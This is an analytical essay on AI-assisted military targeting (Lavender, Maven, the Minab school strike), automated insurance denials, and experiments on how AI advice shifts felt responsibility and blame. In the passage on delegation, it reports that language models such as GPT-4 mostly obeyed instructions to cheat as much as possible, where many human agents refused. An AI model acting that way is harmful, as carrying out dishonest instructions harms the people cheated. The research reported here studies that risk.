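Commanders' decisions may have mattered more than the 20-second review, which attracted most of the attention. One of those decisions was where to set the score at which a person became a target. B. told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that superiors shouted at the officers to bring more. With a lower threshold, the system began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that the army routinely ran its AI systems with as little as 80 per cent confidence that a target was legitimate. If those scores were accurate, up to one in five of the people right at the threshold would be marked by mistake, and a smaller share of those with higher scores.

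Lowering a threshold adds recommendations that are worse than average and leaves reviewers less time for each one. In the invented example, suppose a lower threshold raises the number of targets from 1,000 to 2,000 and the bad share from 5 to 10 per cent. The number of bad recommendations rises from 50 to 200, the catch rate falls to 67 per cent, and the reviewers approve about 67 bad ones instead of 10. The earlier accuracy check also no longer applies, because staff did it on a list with a higher threshold.

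Amoroso and colleagues call this induced scarcity of time. An incoming missile unavoidably leaves defenders only a few minutes, but in Gaza, superiors reportedly created the shortage by judging staff on how many targets they produced.

Commanders also decided how many civilians a strike could kill. Two of +972 Magazine's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation, traced the limit of 20 to an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October. It drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, many more than the six intelligence officers +972 interviewed. According to Country News, the army acknowledged to the Times that its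 rules of engagement had changed but insisted that its forces had followed the law.

These limits matter most when the recommendation is accurate. According to the officers, Lavender identified nine people in ten correctly, and the army preferred to strike them at home at night, when their families were there, so even perfect identification would not have saved those families. The officers said each strike also needed an assessment of collateral damage. But Nukta reports that this assessment sometimes relied on what the New York Times called a "crude statistical model", and +972 Magazine's sources said that automated software miscounted the people in a house.

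Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, warns that numerical cutoffs for civilian deaths can turn a judgement about proportionality into a calculation, and that the speed and scale of AI make this more dangerous. A cutoff also applies to each strike separately, so a thousand strikes with five expected civilian deaths each would all pass a limit of 20, although together they would be expected to kill 5,000 civilians. The IDF denies that it approves strikes by category and says it assesses the military advantage and expected harm of each one.

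The evidence on the main points stands as follows:

| Claim | Evidence for it | The army's position |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts used Gospel and Lavender | Press reports and army statements | Confirms it |
| Commanders loosened the rules after 7 October | Interviews by two separate groups of reporters | Accepts that the rules changed, and maintains that strikes stayed lawful |
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people | Four unnamed officers | Denies that such a kill list existed |
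| Reviews of junior targets lasted about 20 seconds | One unnamed officer for the time, several for the minimal check | States that analysts must examine every target independently |

### Insurance claims refused in bulk

Very short reviews also occur outside war. In March 2023, the news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, about a large American health insurer. Software called PxDx compared each patient's diagnosis with the tests and procedures that Cigna accepted for it, and flagged any mismatch. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

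Even when the software applied Cigna's list correctly, a doctor would have had to open the patient's file to find out whether that patient needed the test. Cigna replied that PxDx was a simple sorting tool and not AI, that it sped up payment for routine procedures, and that it did not deny anyone care because the review happened after treatment. The timing of the review and the patient's right to appeal do make these denials different from a military strike, but a patient who loses an appeal still has to pay the bill.

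Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the judge dismissed some claims and let others continue, without deciding whether the refusals were lawful.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Gaza offers no clear comparison with the same war fought without AI. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, attempted a before-and-after comparison for US strikes in Somalia, where the military introduced Project Maven's computer vision in December 2017. The Intercept published the analysis with Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm and has tracked alleged US strikes in Somalia since 2007. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) sets out the figures, to which the last row here adds a simple division:

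| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional civilian deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians if deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39. The other 19 came from a higher death toll per strike.

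Neither part of the rise can be attributed to Maven, because the US government changed its rules at about the same time. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities" in 2017. Before then, a strike required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilian would be harmed. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) adds that approval moved from the White House down the chain of command. These changes would be expected to produce more strikes and more deaths per strike even without AI. The designation came in March (The Intercept, 2020), so the looser rules already covered about nine months of the "before" period, which makes the comparison even harder to interpret.

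The number of deaths is also disputed. The Intercept reported that by early 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia. Nobody outside the military can tell which strikes used Maven, because that information is classified. *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes a military spokesperson who told Airwars in March 2026 that there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI. If that is right, the military can't tell either.

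Shabibi concludes that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That is a fair reading of the figures, but they don't prove that Maven increased harm either. They also concern early software that detected objects in video, years before Maven could rank targets or draft legal arguments. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war".

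One strike from that period shows how detection can add work for reviewers in the middle of an operation. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and someone then had to work out who was in it while the raid was under way. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

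### The case for speed

Armed forces have good reasons to want faster decisions. A launcher may fire or drive away while staff complete a folder, and soldiers under attack can't wait half an hour for each answer. Delaying a strike may also leave civilians unprotected. The IDF points out that Hamas hides tens of thousands of fighters and many military sites among civilians, so analysts must search huge amounts of intelligence to tell them apart. Dorsey is critical of these systems but accepts that they can sometimes help prevent violations of the law of war. CNA's *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* argues that making military AI safe is only half of the duty to protect civilians, and looks for ways AI could actively reduce harm.

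Some officers who used Lavender also defended it. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and grieving, angry people may choose targets badly. Another officer argued that review time should go to targets who were senior commanders, since there was no time to investigate every junior militant. This is a sensible way to avoid missing important targets, but it protects civilians poorly. Killing a junior militant brings less military advantage, so the law permits less civilian harm in the attempt, and a wrongly marked man's family is in the same danger whatever rank the software gave him.

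The strongest argument is that fast software can give reviewers more time to check each target. If a reviewer spends 20 of the 28.8 minutes per target gathering information, 8.8 remain for checking it. If software cuts the gathering to 2 minutes, 26.8 remain. Commanders could then double the number of targets and still leave 12.4 minutes to check each one. Checking time would fall below 8.8 minutes only above about 2,700 targets, roughly 2.7 times the original number. The reported rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day was far larger, and would have been a 730-fold increase if it had lasted a year.

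Amoroso and colleagues doubt that AI saves this much time in practice. They use the example of nuclear early warning. Leaders would have 30 minutes or less between a launch and impact, and some experts hope that AI could leave them more of that time by detecting the launch sooner. But even a very accurate detector might occasionally report missiles that don't exist, so leaders would have to verify the warning before acting on it, and verification is slow when nobody can see how the system reached its answer. The same problem applies to the 1,000 targets. If reviewers need 18 minutes to compare the software's summary with the original intelligence, they have used up all the time the software saved.

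## How AI advice changes felt responsibility and blame

A reviewer who had too little time to check a target may still have to answer for the strike. The responsibility that reviewer feels, the blame other people assign and the blame the reviewer deserves can be very different. A driver who hits a child that ran into the road may feel guilty for years although nobody blames them, while a manager may feel no guilt about a harm that everyone else considers their fault. Experiments can measure felt responsibility and assigned blame, but deciding how much blame someone deserves requires moral and legal argument.

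Felt responsibility matters partly because people do harm more easily when they can see an authority as responsible for it, according to Bandura's theory of moral disengagement. A reviewer might come to see a targeting system as that kind of authority.

### One option or several

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people feel less responsible when software narrows their options. In the study, 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone that flew by itself in ten short videos. In each video the drone ran into a problem, such as a low battery or strong wind, and the participant had up to seven seconds to respond. One group could choose any of six actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately. For the other groups, an AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. Everyone could also reject all the actions.

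In each of the first nine videos, participants could choose the one action that would save the drone. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that all participants would have at least one crash to judge. They then rated how far they agreed with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone".

Participants with one option felt less responsible than those in each of the other groups. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and understood it less well. The groups with two, four and six options did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt. People with one option also decided faster and saved more drones, but this was almost inevitable because the only action they could select was the right one. A less reliable AI would sometimes have left them with only a wrong action to select.

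Faas and colleagues explain the result with the two conditions for moral responsibility described earlier, knowledge and making a difference. Someone with two options has to compare them, can give a reason for the choice, and can later imagine having chosen the other. Someone with one option can compare it only with refusing. Adding a second option therefore lets the person choose instead of just confirm, while adding a third or fourth only gives them more to compare.

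However, people could feel more responsible without having more control. Nobody could have saved the tenth drone, yet people who had chosen between two useless actions felt more responsible for the crash than people who had been given only one. A designer could exploit this by adding an option that no sensible person would pick. If a strike proposal offered plan A and a plan to flatten the whole street, the reviewer might feel they had made a real choice, and others might blame them for it, even though the second plan gave them no useful control. Faas and colleagues warn against such "pseudo-choices" and argue that offering them should not satisfy legal requirements for human oversight.

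Participants may not have seen refusal as a real choice. They rejected every action offered in less than 2 per cent of the 2,800 decisions. (The counts for the four groups add up to 50 rejections, 22 of them in the group with one option, but the paper's discussion gives a total of 44.) Rejections were probably rare because they left the drone in trouble. Rejecting a strike, by contrast, spares the people it would have killed. A reviewer with "approve" and "reject" buttons may therefore feel more responsible than the one-option group did, provided that refusing is realistic.

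*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that people with one option felt less autonomous and found the work less meaningful than the others did, and that the gap grew over the ten rounds. Such a trend could matter to someone who approves recommendations every day for months.

Among people with at least two options, those who felt more autonomous also saved a larger share of drones, about five percentage points more for each point on the seven-point autonomy scale. But participants learned after each decision whether they had saved the drone, so success may have made them feel more autonomous, rather than the other way around.

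### Cadets with an AI adviser

*Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) studied military cadets who played drone operators on a battlefield. The cadets decided whether to attack based on the presence of enemies and the risk of collateral damage. They worked without AI in one block of trials, with an "aggressive" AI in another, and with a "conservative" AI in a third.

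The AI's advice influenced the cadets' decisions in morally hard cases. The cadets also said they felt less responsible when working with either AI, even though the two had opposite leanings. This suggests that the cadets were not simply looking for an excuse to attack.

The researchers also measured the cadets' sense of agency, the feeling that they themselves caused an action and its effects. Their pilot experiment, described in *Fire! Do Not Fire!* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2023), illustrates the method. A participant presses a key to confirm a decision, hears a tone 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 seconds later, and estimates the delay. People usually judge the delay to be shorter when they acted voluntarily than when something made them act. Psychologists call this effect intentional binding and treat a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

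This implicit measure doesn't ask people about responsibility, so they can't easily adjust their answers to look good. For the explicit measure, the cadets in the pilot rated how responsible they felt for their decisions from −100 (not at all) to 100 (entirely).

In the 2025 experiment, the implicit measure was higher in morally hard cases than in easy ones, while stated responsibility was lower with either AI than without one. Both results can hold because they come from different comparisons. A cadet may feel more closely connected to a key press when lives depend on it and still say that an AI adviser shares responsibility for the decision.

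The two measures may also capture different things. Estimating a delay reflects the immediate experience of acting. Rating responsibility requires a judgement about who contributed what, which depends more on social context. An armed force checking whether its officers still feel responsible could therefore get different answers from the two measures.

The pilot gives reason to be cautious about the implicit measure. In it, 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy saw a schematic radar screen with enemies and groups of allied soldiers. Leaving an enemy alone would cost five allied lives, while attacking could kill 10, 20 or 30 allies, with a probability that depended on their distance from the target. The cadets worked with three levels of help:

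| Help from the system | Average stated responsibility (−100 to 100) |
|---|---|
| A coloured area around the enemy | 84.1 |
| The same, plus a scale showing the risk to allies | 71.7 |
| The coloured area, plus a yes-or-no recommendation | 58.6 |

Cadets reported feeling significantly less responsible with either the risk scale or the recommendation than with the coloured area alone. The risk scale didn't tell anyone what to do, so calculating a risk for the cadets was apparently enough to make them feel less responsible for the decision.

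The type of help had no significant effect on the implicit measure. In morally hard cases, this measure fell, whereas it rose in the later experiment. The researchers suggested that people may distance themselves from actions that could turn out badly, but they also reported a software flaw that may have distributed the delays unevenly among the types of case. The evidence on stated responsibility is therefore more consistent than the evidence on the implicit measure.

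Feeling less responsible did not make the cadets in the pilot noticeably more willing to attack. They attacked in 54 per cent of the hard cases, and the type of help did not significantly affect how often they attacked, although the researchers had predicted it would. The recommended choice was the one with the lowest expected allied losses, and cadets made that choice slightly more often with a recommendation (95.8 per cent of the time) than with the risk scale (92.6 per cent). People may therefore feel less responsible but decide just as well or better, at least when the advice is good.

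A third experiment by the team added time pressure. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) gave 36 cadets and officers either 4 or 15 seconds for each decision. The scenarios included risks to civilians, and participants rated their responsibility after seeing the outcome. The average rating was 75.2 without AI and 69.1 with it. It was also lower with 4 seconds (70.8) than with 15 (73.3). The gap between time limits was slightly wider in morally hard cases (70.3 and 73.8).

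These are small changes on a 200-point scale, and participants with an AI still felt largely responsible. Their lower ratings may have been accurate, because someone who receives useful advice has not made the decision alone. But if an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each feel slightly less responsible because of the software, and each relies on the other two, the total effect could be larger than an experiment that tests people individually would show.

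### Acting under orders

Research on obedience suggests that responsibility doesn't simply pass from one person to another. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers take turns as a commander, an agent who gave electric shocks and a victim. An implicit measure indicated that both commanders and agents under orders had a reduced sense of agency. In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) note that dividing a task among several people in a hierarchy can spread responsibility between them, which may make harmful acts easier.

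Military experience may change how orders affect people's sense of agency. In *The effect of military training on the sense of agency* (Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues, 2020), participants could give a "victim" painful shocks for money, either by their own choice or on an experimenter's orders. They estimated the delay between each key press and a tone, which served as a measure of their sense of agency. As expected, civilian students had a weaker sense of agency under orders than when they chose freely. Junior cadets showed no significant difference, and their sense of agency was already weaker than the students' when they chose freely.

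A second study compared 28 junior cadets, 30 senior cadets and 27 privates. Like the civilians, the senior cadets had a stronger sense of agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders, while the junior cadets and privates again showed no significant difference. Caspar and colleagues suggest that officer training, which emphasizes personal responsibility, may strengthen the sense of agency.

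The study compared different people rather than following the same cadets through their training, so another explanation is that cadets with a weak sense of agency drop out. But the junior cadets who had stayed in the military had a weaker sense of agency than those who had left, which counts against this explanation. If training does make the difference, officers may respond to AI advice differently from both students and privates.

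Soldiers normally have a legal duty to obey orders, though they must refuse illegal ones. They have no such duty to follow a recommendation, so AI advice should leave people with a greater sense of agency than orders do. The difference shrinks when superiors expect staff to accept the system's output, as the intelligence officers who used Lavender described.

### Handing a task to a machine

People sometimes ask a machine to act for them instead of asking it for advice. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a simple game. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and received one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had rolled. Some made the reports themselves, and others gave instructions to a machine. In two experiments with 1,398 people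 in total, the proportion who were honest depended greatly on how they gave those instructions:

| How the participant made the reports | Approximate share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls personally | 95% |
| Gave the machine an exact rule for each number | 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

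To cheat with exact rules, a person had to write something like "if I roll a 2, report a 6". With the dial, they could ask for profit without specifying a lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating morally easier, because people can avoid seeing themselves as having asked for a lie.

The 15 per cent figure depends partly on a strict definition. The researchers counted anyone who chose a setting other than "maximize accuracy" as cheating at least partly, and the dial had five settings between the two ends. But the main results held when they measured the reported numbers instead, and when they changed the dial's labels.

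The vagueness of the instruction may matter more than the use of a machine. In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and a machine. By their own account, participants asked for dishonesty in about a quarter of these instructions, and there was no clear evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. *Tempted to cheat?* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development), an interview with two of the researchers, mentions follow-up work in which people were less likely to misuse a setting labelled "maximize cheating" than one labelled "maximize profit".

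When told to cheat as much as possible, about half of the human agents refused, even though the researchers paid them to comply. The language models (GPT-4 and others of its generation) mostly obeyed. Giving a task to a machine can therefore remove a subordinate who might have objected, as well as make the person in charge feel less responsible.

People may also use a machine to make selfishness more comfortable. Tontrup and Sprigman (2025), in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, gave participants $10 to divide between themselves and a stranger. Participants could involve ChatGPT in the transfer, although it would only tell the stranger a code needed for payment and the experiment would take much longer. About 35 per cent did so, and they gave the stranger significantly less than other participants. Tontrup and Sprigman also ran a version with an ordinary computer program following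 the same procedure, to check that ChatGPT's apparent ability to take responsibility mattered.

People with a generous disposition were more likely to use the AI than selfish people, as one would expect if using it eased their discomfort about keeping the money. This is evidence against the possibility that those who chose the AI had already planned to give less. Participants who assigned more responsibility to the AI were also more likely to use it.

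Someone who approves a recommendation sees a particular building and plan, so they can't claim ignorance as easily as someone who delegates a task and doesn't have to look at any particular lie or harm. The person who delegates also starts the wrongdoing, while a reviewer responds to a proposal. The delegation experiments therefore apply most directly to people who give a targeting system its goals, such as a commander who demands more targets or lowers the score needed to make someone a target. They also apply to reviewers if the screen describes the plan vaguely, because approving a plan that scores "86 out of 100" may require little more thought about the people who will die than setting a dial does.

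### How observers divide the blame

*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) reports a laboratory experiment in which decision-makers avoided punishment more easily by delegating to machines than to people. But observers don't always blame the machine, and their judgements depend on who they think made the important choice.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked about 160 people to judge a story in which an AI system steals money by hacking bank accounts. They varied whether the user or the AI chose the goal and the method. Participants then rated each one's blame from 0 to 100:

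| Who made the choices | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the method | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People blamed the user less when the AI had chosen the method, but still blamed the user considerably. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking, participants saw the human as more of a cause than an AI in the same position. In a further experiment, participants also saw the developer as a major cause of the harm. Including the developer in the story reduced the causal responsibility they assigned to the user, but not to the AI.

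No row of the table exactly describes a reviewer. The software chooses the method, as in the second row, but the reviewer sees and approves it before anything happens. Observers might therefore blame a reviewer who approves a strike almost as much as the user who ordered the hacking, though they might blame the reviewer less if the harm was hidden on another screen. The experiment didn't test either possibility.

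Working with an AI can increase the blame a person receives. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies in which about 1,800 participants were told about a two-member team at a bank. The team had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against loan applicants, and nobody could tell which member had caused it. Participants rated the human member's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher on a 100-point scale when the other member was an AI than when both were human.

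This happened both when participants judged someone else and when they imagined being the team member. In one study, outside observers gave the human team member 65.6 points for a serious harm if the colleague was an AI, and 51.4 if the colleague was another human. Nyilasy and colleagues attribute the difference to autonomy. Participants saw the AI as acting within limits that people had set, so they expected the human team member to have used judgement and stepped in.

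The Belgian cadets, by contrast, said they felt less responsible when working with an AI. Both results can be true, because the cadets compared working with an AI to working without one, while the bank studies compared an AI colleague to a human colleague. A person may feel most responsible alone, slightly less with an AI, and less again with a human colleague who could have objected. The bank participants also only imagined the mistake, while the cadets made their own decisions in a simulation.

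The people who oversaw the delivery drone judged how responsible the AI, its developer and they themselves were for the crash. Every group held the AI and the developer about equally responsible. According to the paper's abstract, these judgements did not change with the number of options, but its results include a significant difference between the one-option and six-option groups in how responsible they held the AI. Faas and colleagues take the ratings as a sign that participants treated the AI as a moral agent, something that can deserve blame. However, participants rated the statement that the system "was responsible for the crash", and they may only have meant that it helped to cause the crash, as people do when they say a faulty brake was responsible.

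Observers may also judge an overseer by a different standard from someone who acts directly. *The presence of automation enhances deontological considerations in moral judgments* reports three experiments with 1,811 people on accidents in which some harm was unavoidable. Participants judged drivers of ordinary cars by whether they had minimised the harm, and drivers of self-driving cars by whether they had intervened. They tended to look more favourably on drivers of self-driving cars who had intervened.

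If this also holds for targeting, a reviewer who overrules the software may receive more sympathy than they expect. That would weaken one reason to follow a recommendation, the fear of being blamed for a wrong override. But observers might judge the reviewer and the driver differently, because a reviewer must act to approve a strike, while a driver who does nothing lets the car continue.

How an AI's role is described can also shift blame. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) describes a study by Petersen and Almor in which participants read about harm after medical advice. Some read the wording "Dr. AI advised", while others read that people had used an AI system to give the advice. The wording changed how participants assigned responsibility, especially among those with little experience of such systems. Lo Bue and colleagues warn that describing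 AI as an agent may shift perceived responsibility from developers and organisations towards the user and the system.

The experiment on recommendation systems mentioned earlier found no such effect, but it measured opinions about AI in general. Wording may matter more when readers are deciding whom to blame for a particular harm. After a mistaken strike, a sentence like "the system nominated the building" may most easily sway readers who have never used a targeting system.

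## The Minab school strike: which checks existed and why they failed

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. The recommendation to strike the site was factually wrong. US targeting records still listed it as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (the Guard), Iran's most powerful military force, although it had been a school for about a decade.

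The fullest public account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), an investigation by Bloomberg News. Its main sources are officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry and asked not to be named. They described small failures that added up, rather than one catastrophic decision. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry's report, so outsiders can't check these officials' account against the evidence they saw.

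### From naval base to school

The building once belonged to a Guard naval base. It was fenced off from the base and became a school more than a decade ago, according to an Associated Press assessment of satellite images published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Defense One (2026) reports that the Pentagon's preliminary inquiry dated the fence to between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images suggest that the dividing walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

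This information was public. The school had a website and had been online for years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. Some pupils were children of Guard officers at the base next door, and others came from local families. UN investigators later found no evidence that anyone used the school for military purposes.

Some American intelligence analysts noticed the changes. In 2019, one of them made notes on the site in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, which supplies targeting information. That database kept listing the site as a Guard facility for almost seven more years.

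### The strike

In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault on Iran. Pentagon staff had to choose strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on Central Command's list. Central Command officers created the coordinates for the Minab strike from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to a New York Times report summarised by Human Rights Watch (2026).

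Staff entered the site into the Maven Smart System along with other potential targets, and it was among those recommended for the first day. In past wars, staff needed hours to prepare such lists and assess how each target fitted the operation's aims. With Maven, they did much of this work in several minutes.

The school was one of more than 1,000 targets US forces hit in the first 24 hours. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the provincial governor put the Minab strike at about 10:45 a.m., roughly an hour after the bombing of Iran began. It was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), a UN fact-finding mission found that a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the lower floor and, after a brief interval, another munition hit the upper floor, where children had moved.

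The mission concluded that the school was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile meant for the base. Amnesty International also found that guided weapons directly hit the school, along with 12 other structures in the Guard compound beside it.

Counts of the dead differ. The UN mission's figure of at least 156 is probably the best available, and Amnesty International reached the same total, including more than 120 children. Bloomberg reported more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Iranian authorities have given totals of 168 and at least 175, and their counts of children are also inconsistent. According to *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026), the judiciary's news agency announced on 3 March that at least 110 schoolchildren had died but listed 66 boys and 54 girls, a total of 120. An internet blackout made independent counting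 harder, and in July there was still no complete list of the dead, according to an Associated Press reconstruction carried by Airwars.

### Five chances to stop it

American procedure gave people several opportunities to notice that the target was a school:

| Check | What it should establish | Public information about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Upkeep of the target database | What the site is now | An analyst noted the changes in 2019, but the database kept the old classification |
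| Vetting by outside intelligence agencies (optional) | Whether the file describes the site correctly | None on whether anyone asked for it |
| Review by civilian-harm staff (customary, not compulsory) | Which civilians are in or near the target | No member of these teams reviewed the site |
| Legal review | Whether the target is lawful | Normal practice for such targets, but no details of this one |
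| Approval by a commander | Whether to strike | None on who approved it or what that person saw |

The five checks were not independent, because several of them relied on the same record. If they had been independent, and each had caught 80 per cent of bad targets, only one bad target in 3,125 would have passed them all (0.2⁵ = 0.00032). A lawyer who reads that a building is a Guard naval facility will conclude that it is a lawful target, and that conclusion is sound if the record is right. The legal check therefore depended on someone else having already found the error. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), military experts said that staff would have removed the site from the list if anyone had identified it as a school.

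Only checks that brought in new information could have caught the error. One was a last look at the targets, which reviewers would normally have taken in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare recent satellite images with older ones. Albergotti could not establish whether anyone asked for this. Without that comparison, he writes, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military. This may be too generous to them, because a recent image would have shown a playground. However, someone who already believed that the compound was military might have mistaken a soccer pitch for a place where sailors exercise.

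Civilian-harm staff were another source of new information. They map where civilians live and gather, and suggest lower-risk strike options. They also help draw up no-strike lists (Michigan Public, 2026). The Biden administration had expanded these teams after an August 2021 drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians whom the military had misidentified.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then dismantled most of them. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he had cut several teams by roughly 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 staff in all, and that Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Officials involved in the inquiry cited the cuts as one reason nobody from these teams reviewed Minab. The other reason was a decision to leave the teams out of planning and operations, so a larger team might not have seen the target either.

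It is also unclear whether a review by these staff would have found the school. Ten people dividing 1,000 targets over an eight-hour shift would have had 4.8 minutes for each, and one person working alone would have had 29 seconds. Five minutes may be enough to look up a place online, if the reviewer searches for the right name in the right language, but half a minute almost certainly isn't.

This calculation assumes that the review had to happen just before the war, but the Minab compound was a fixed site that staff could have checked in any quiet week since 2017. According to Albergotti, it was probably on a list that the United States had built up over decades. The rush in February removed the last opportunities to find the error, but it doesn't explain why the error was still there.

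### When no warning appears

Some staff at Central Command relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag outdated information or inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, according to the officials involved in the inquiry. The officials did not make clear why the staff expected this.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data "nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data's quality. They added that users quite often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract specifies.

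A screen with no warning looks the same whether Maven compared its sources of data and found no conflict or never compared them. Because Maven combines many sources, a user might reasonably but mistakenly suppose that it also compares them and warns when they disagree, and so assume that a target without a warning has passed a check. A target that arrives with coordinates, a category and a rank also gives the impression that somebody has already examined it.

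An example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 5 in every 100 targets rest on outdated intelligence, and that a reviewer believes the software flags 90 per cent of those and never flags a sound target. If the reviewer were right, an average of 95.5 targets in 100 would appear without a warning, and 0.5 of those would be outdated, or about 1 in 190. If the software doesn't look for outdated intelligence, all 100 appear without a warning and 5 are outdated, or 1 in 20. The reviewer would then underestimate the risk almost tenfold and have less reason to spend ten minutes searching for a newer photograph.

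Participants in the prescribing experiment described earlier also missed errors that the software had not flagged, but that software was designed to warn of errors. At Minab, staff apparently relied on a warning that the supplier did not think was its job to give.

After the strike, Palantir added the missing check. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that Maven can now "re-review underlying intelligence to identify factors that would disqualify a target" and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The same person said it has already caught some anomalies. No published figures show how many it catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

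With the new feature, the absence of a warning is more informative than it was in February, but only about information the software can access. If it has access to recent images, it might detect a playground in a supposed naval facility. It could not find the analyst's note from 2019, which was in a system it has no connection to. Staff who expected too much of Maven before the strike might rely on it even more now that it does part of what they expected.

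### Humans, AI or both

The argument about AI's part in the strike began within days. On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, according to a Military Times article that UNDEF, an Argentine university, republished as *El mortal ataque a una escuela en Irán ensombrece el impulso*. Central Command declined to discuss whether AI had a role, citing the investigation.

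In an early account of the failure, which Semafor published on 18 March, Albergotti cited former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign. They blamed the people who gather intelligence, study satellite photographs and build target lists. They thought AI would have been unlikely to make the same mistake, since software can examine far more images and documents than people can. They said the military used AI mainly for unknown or moving targets, while the Minab compound was a fixed target that people had identified long before.

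Six months later, the officials in Bloomberg's investigation named over-reliance on AI as one of the causes. They had worked on the inquiry, so they were better placed to know than sources familiar with only parts of the campaign. Their account contradicts Albergotti's headline but much less of his article. In both accounts, the error came from records that people failed to update, and in neither did software mistake a school for a naval base. The officials added that one reason nobody caught the error was that some staff thought the software was checking for such errors.

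Albergotti may also be right that AI could have prevented the disaster, since an automated comparison of old and new images, or an internet search, might have revealed the school. But software that could perform a check protects no one unless someone has set it up to do so, and a user who overestimates what it already does is less likely to ask for that check. Albergotti quotes a warning about this from Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven, who foresaw a risk of "short-circuiting critical human review".

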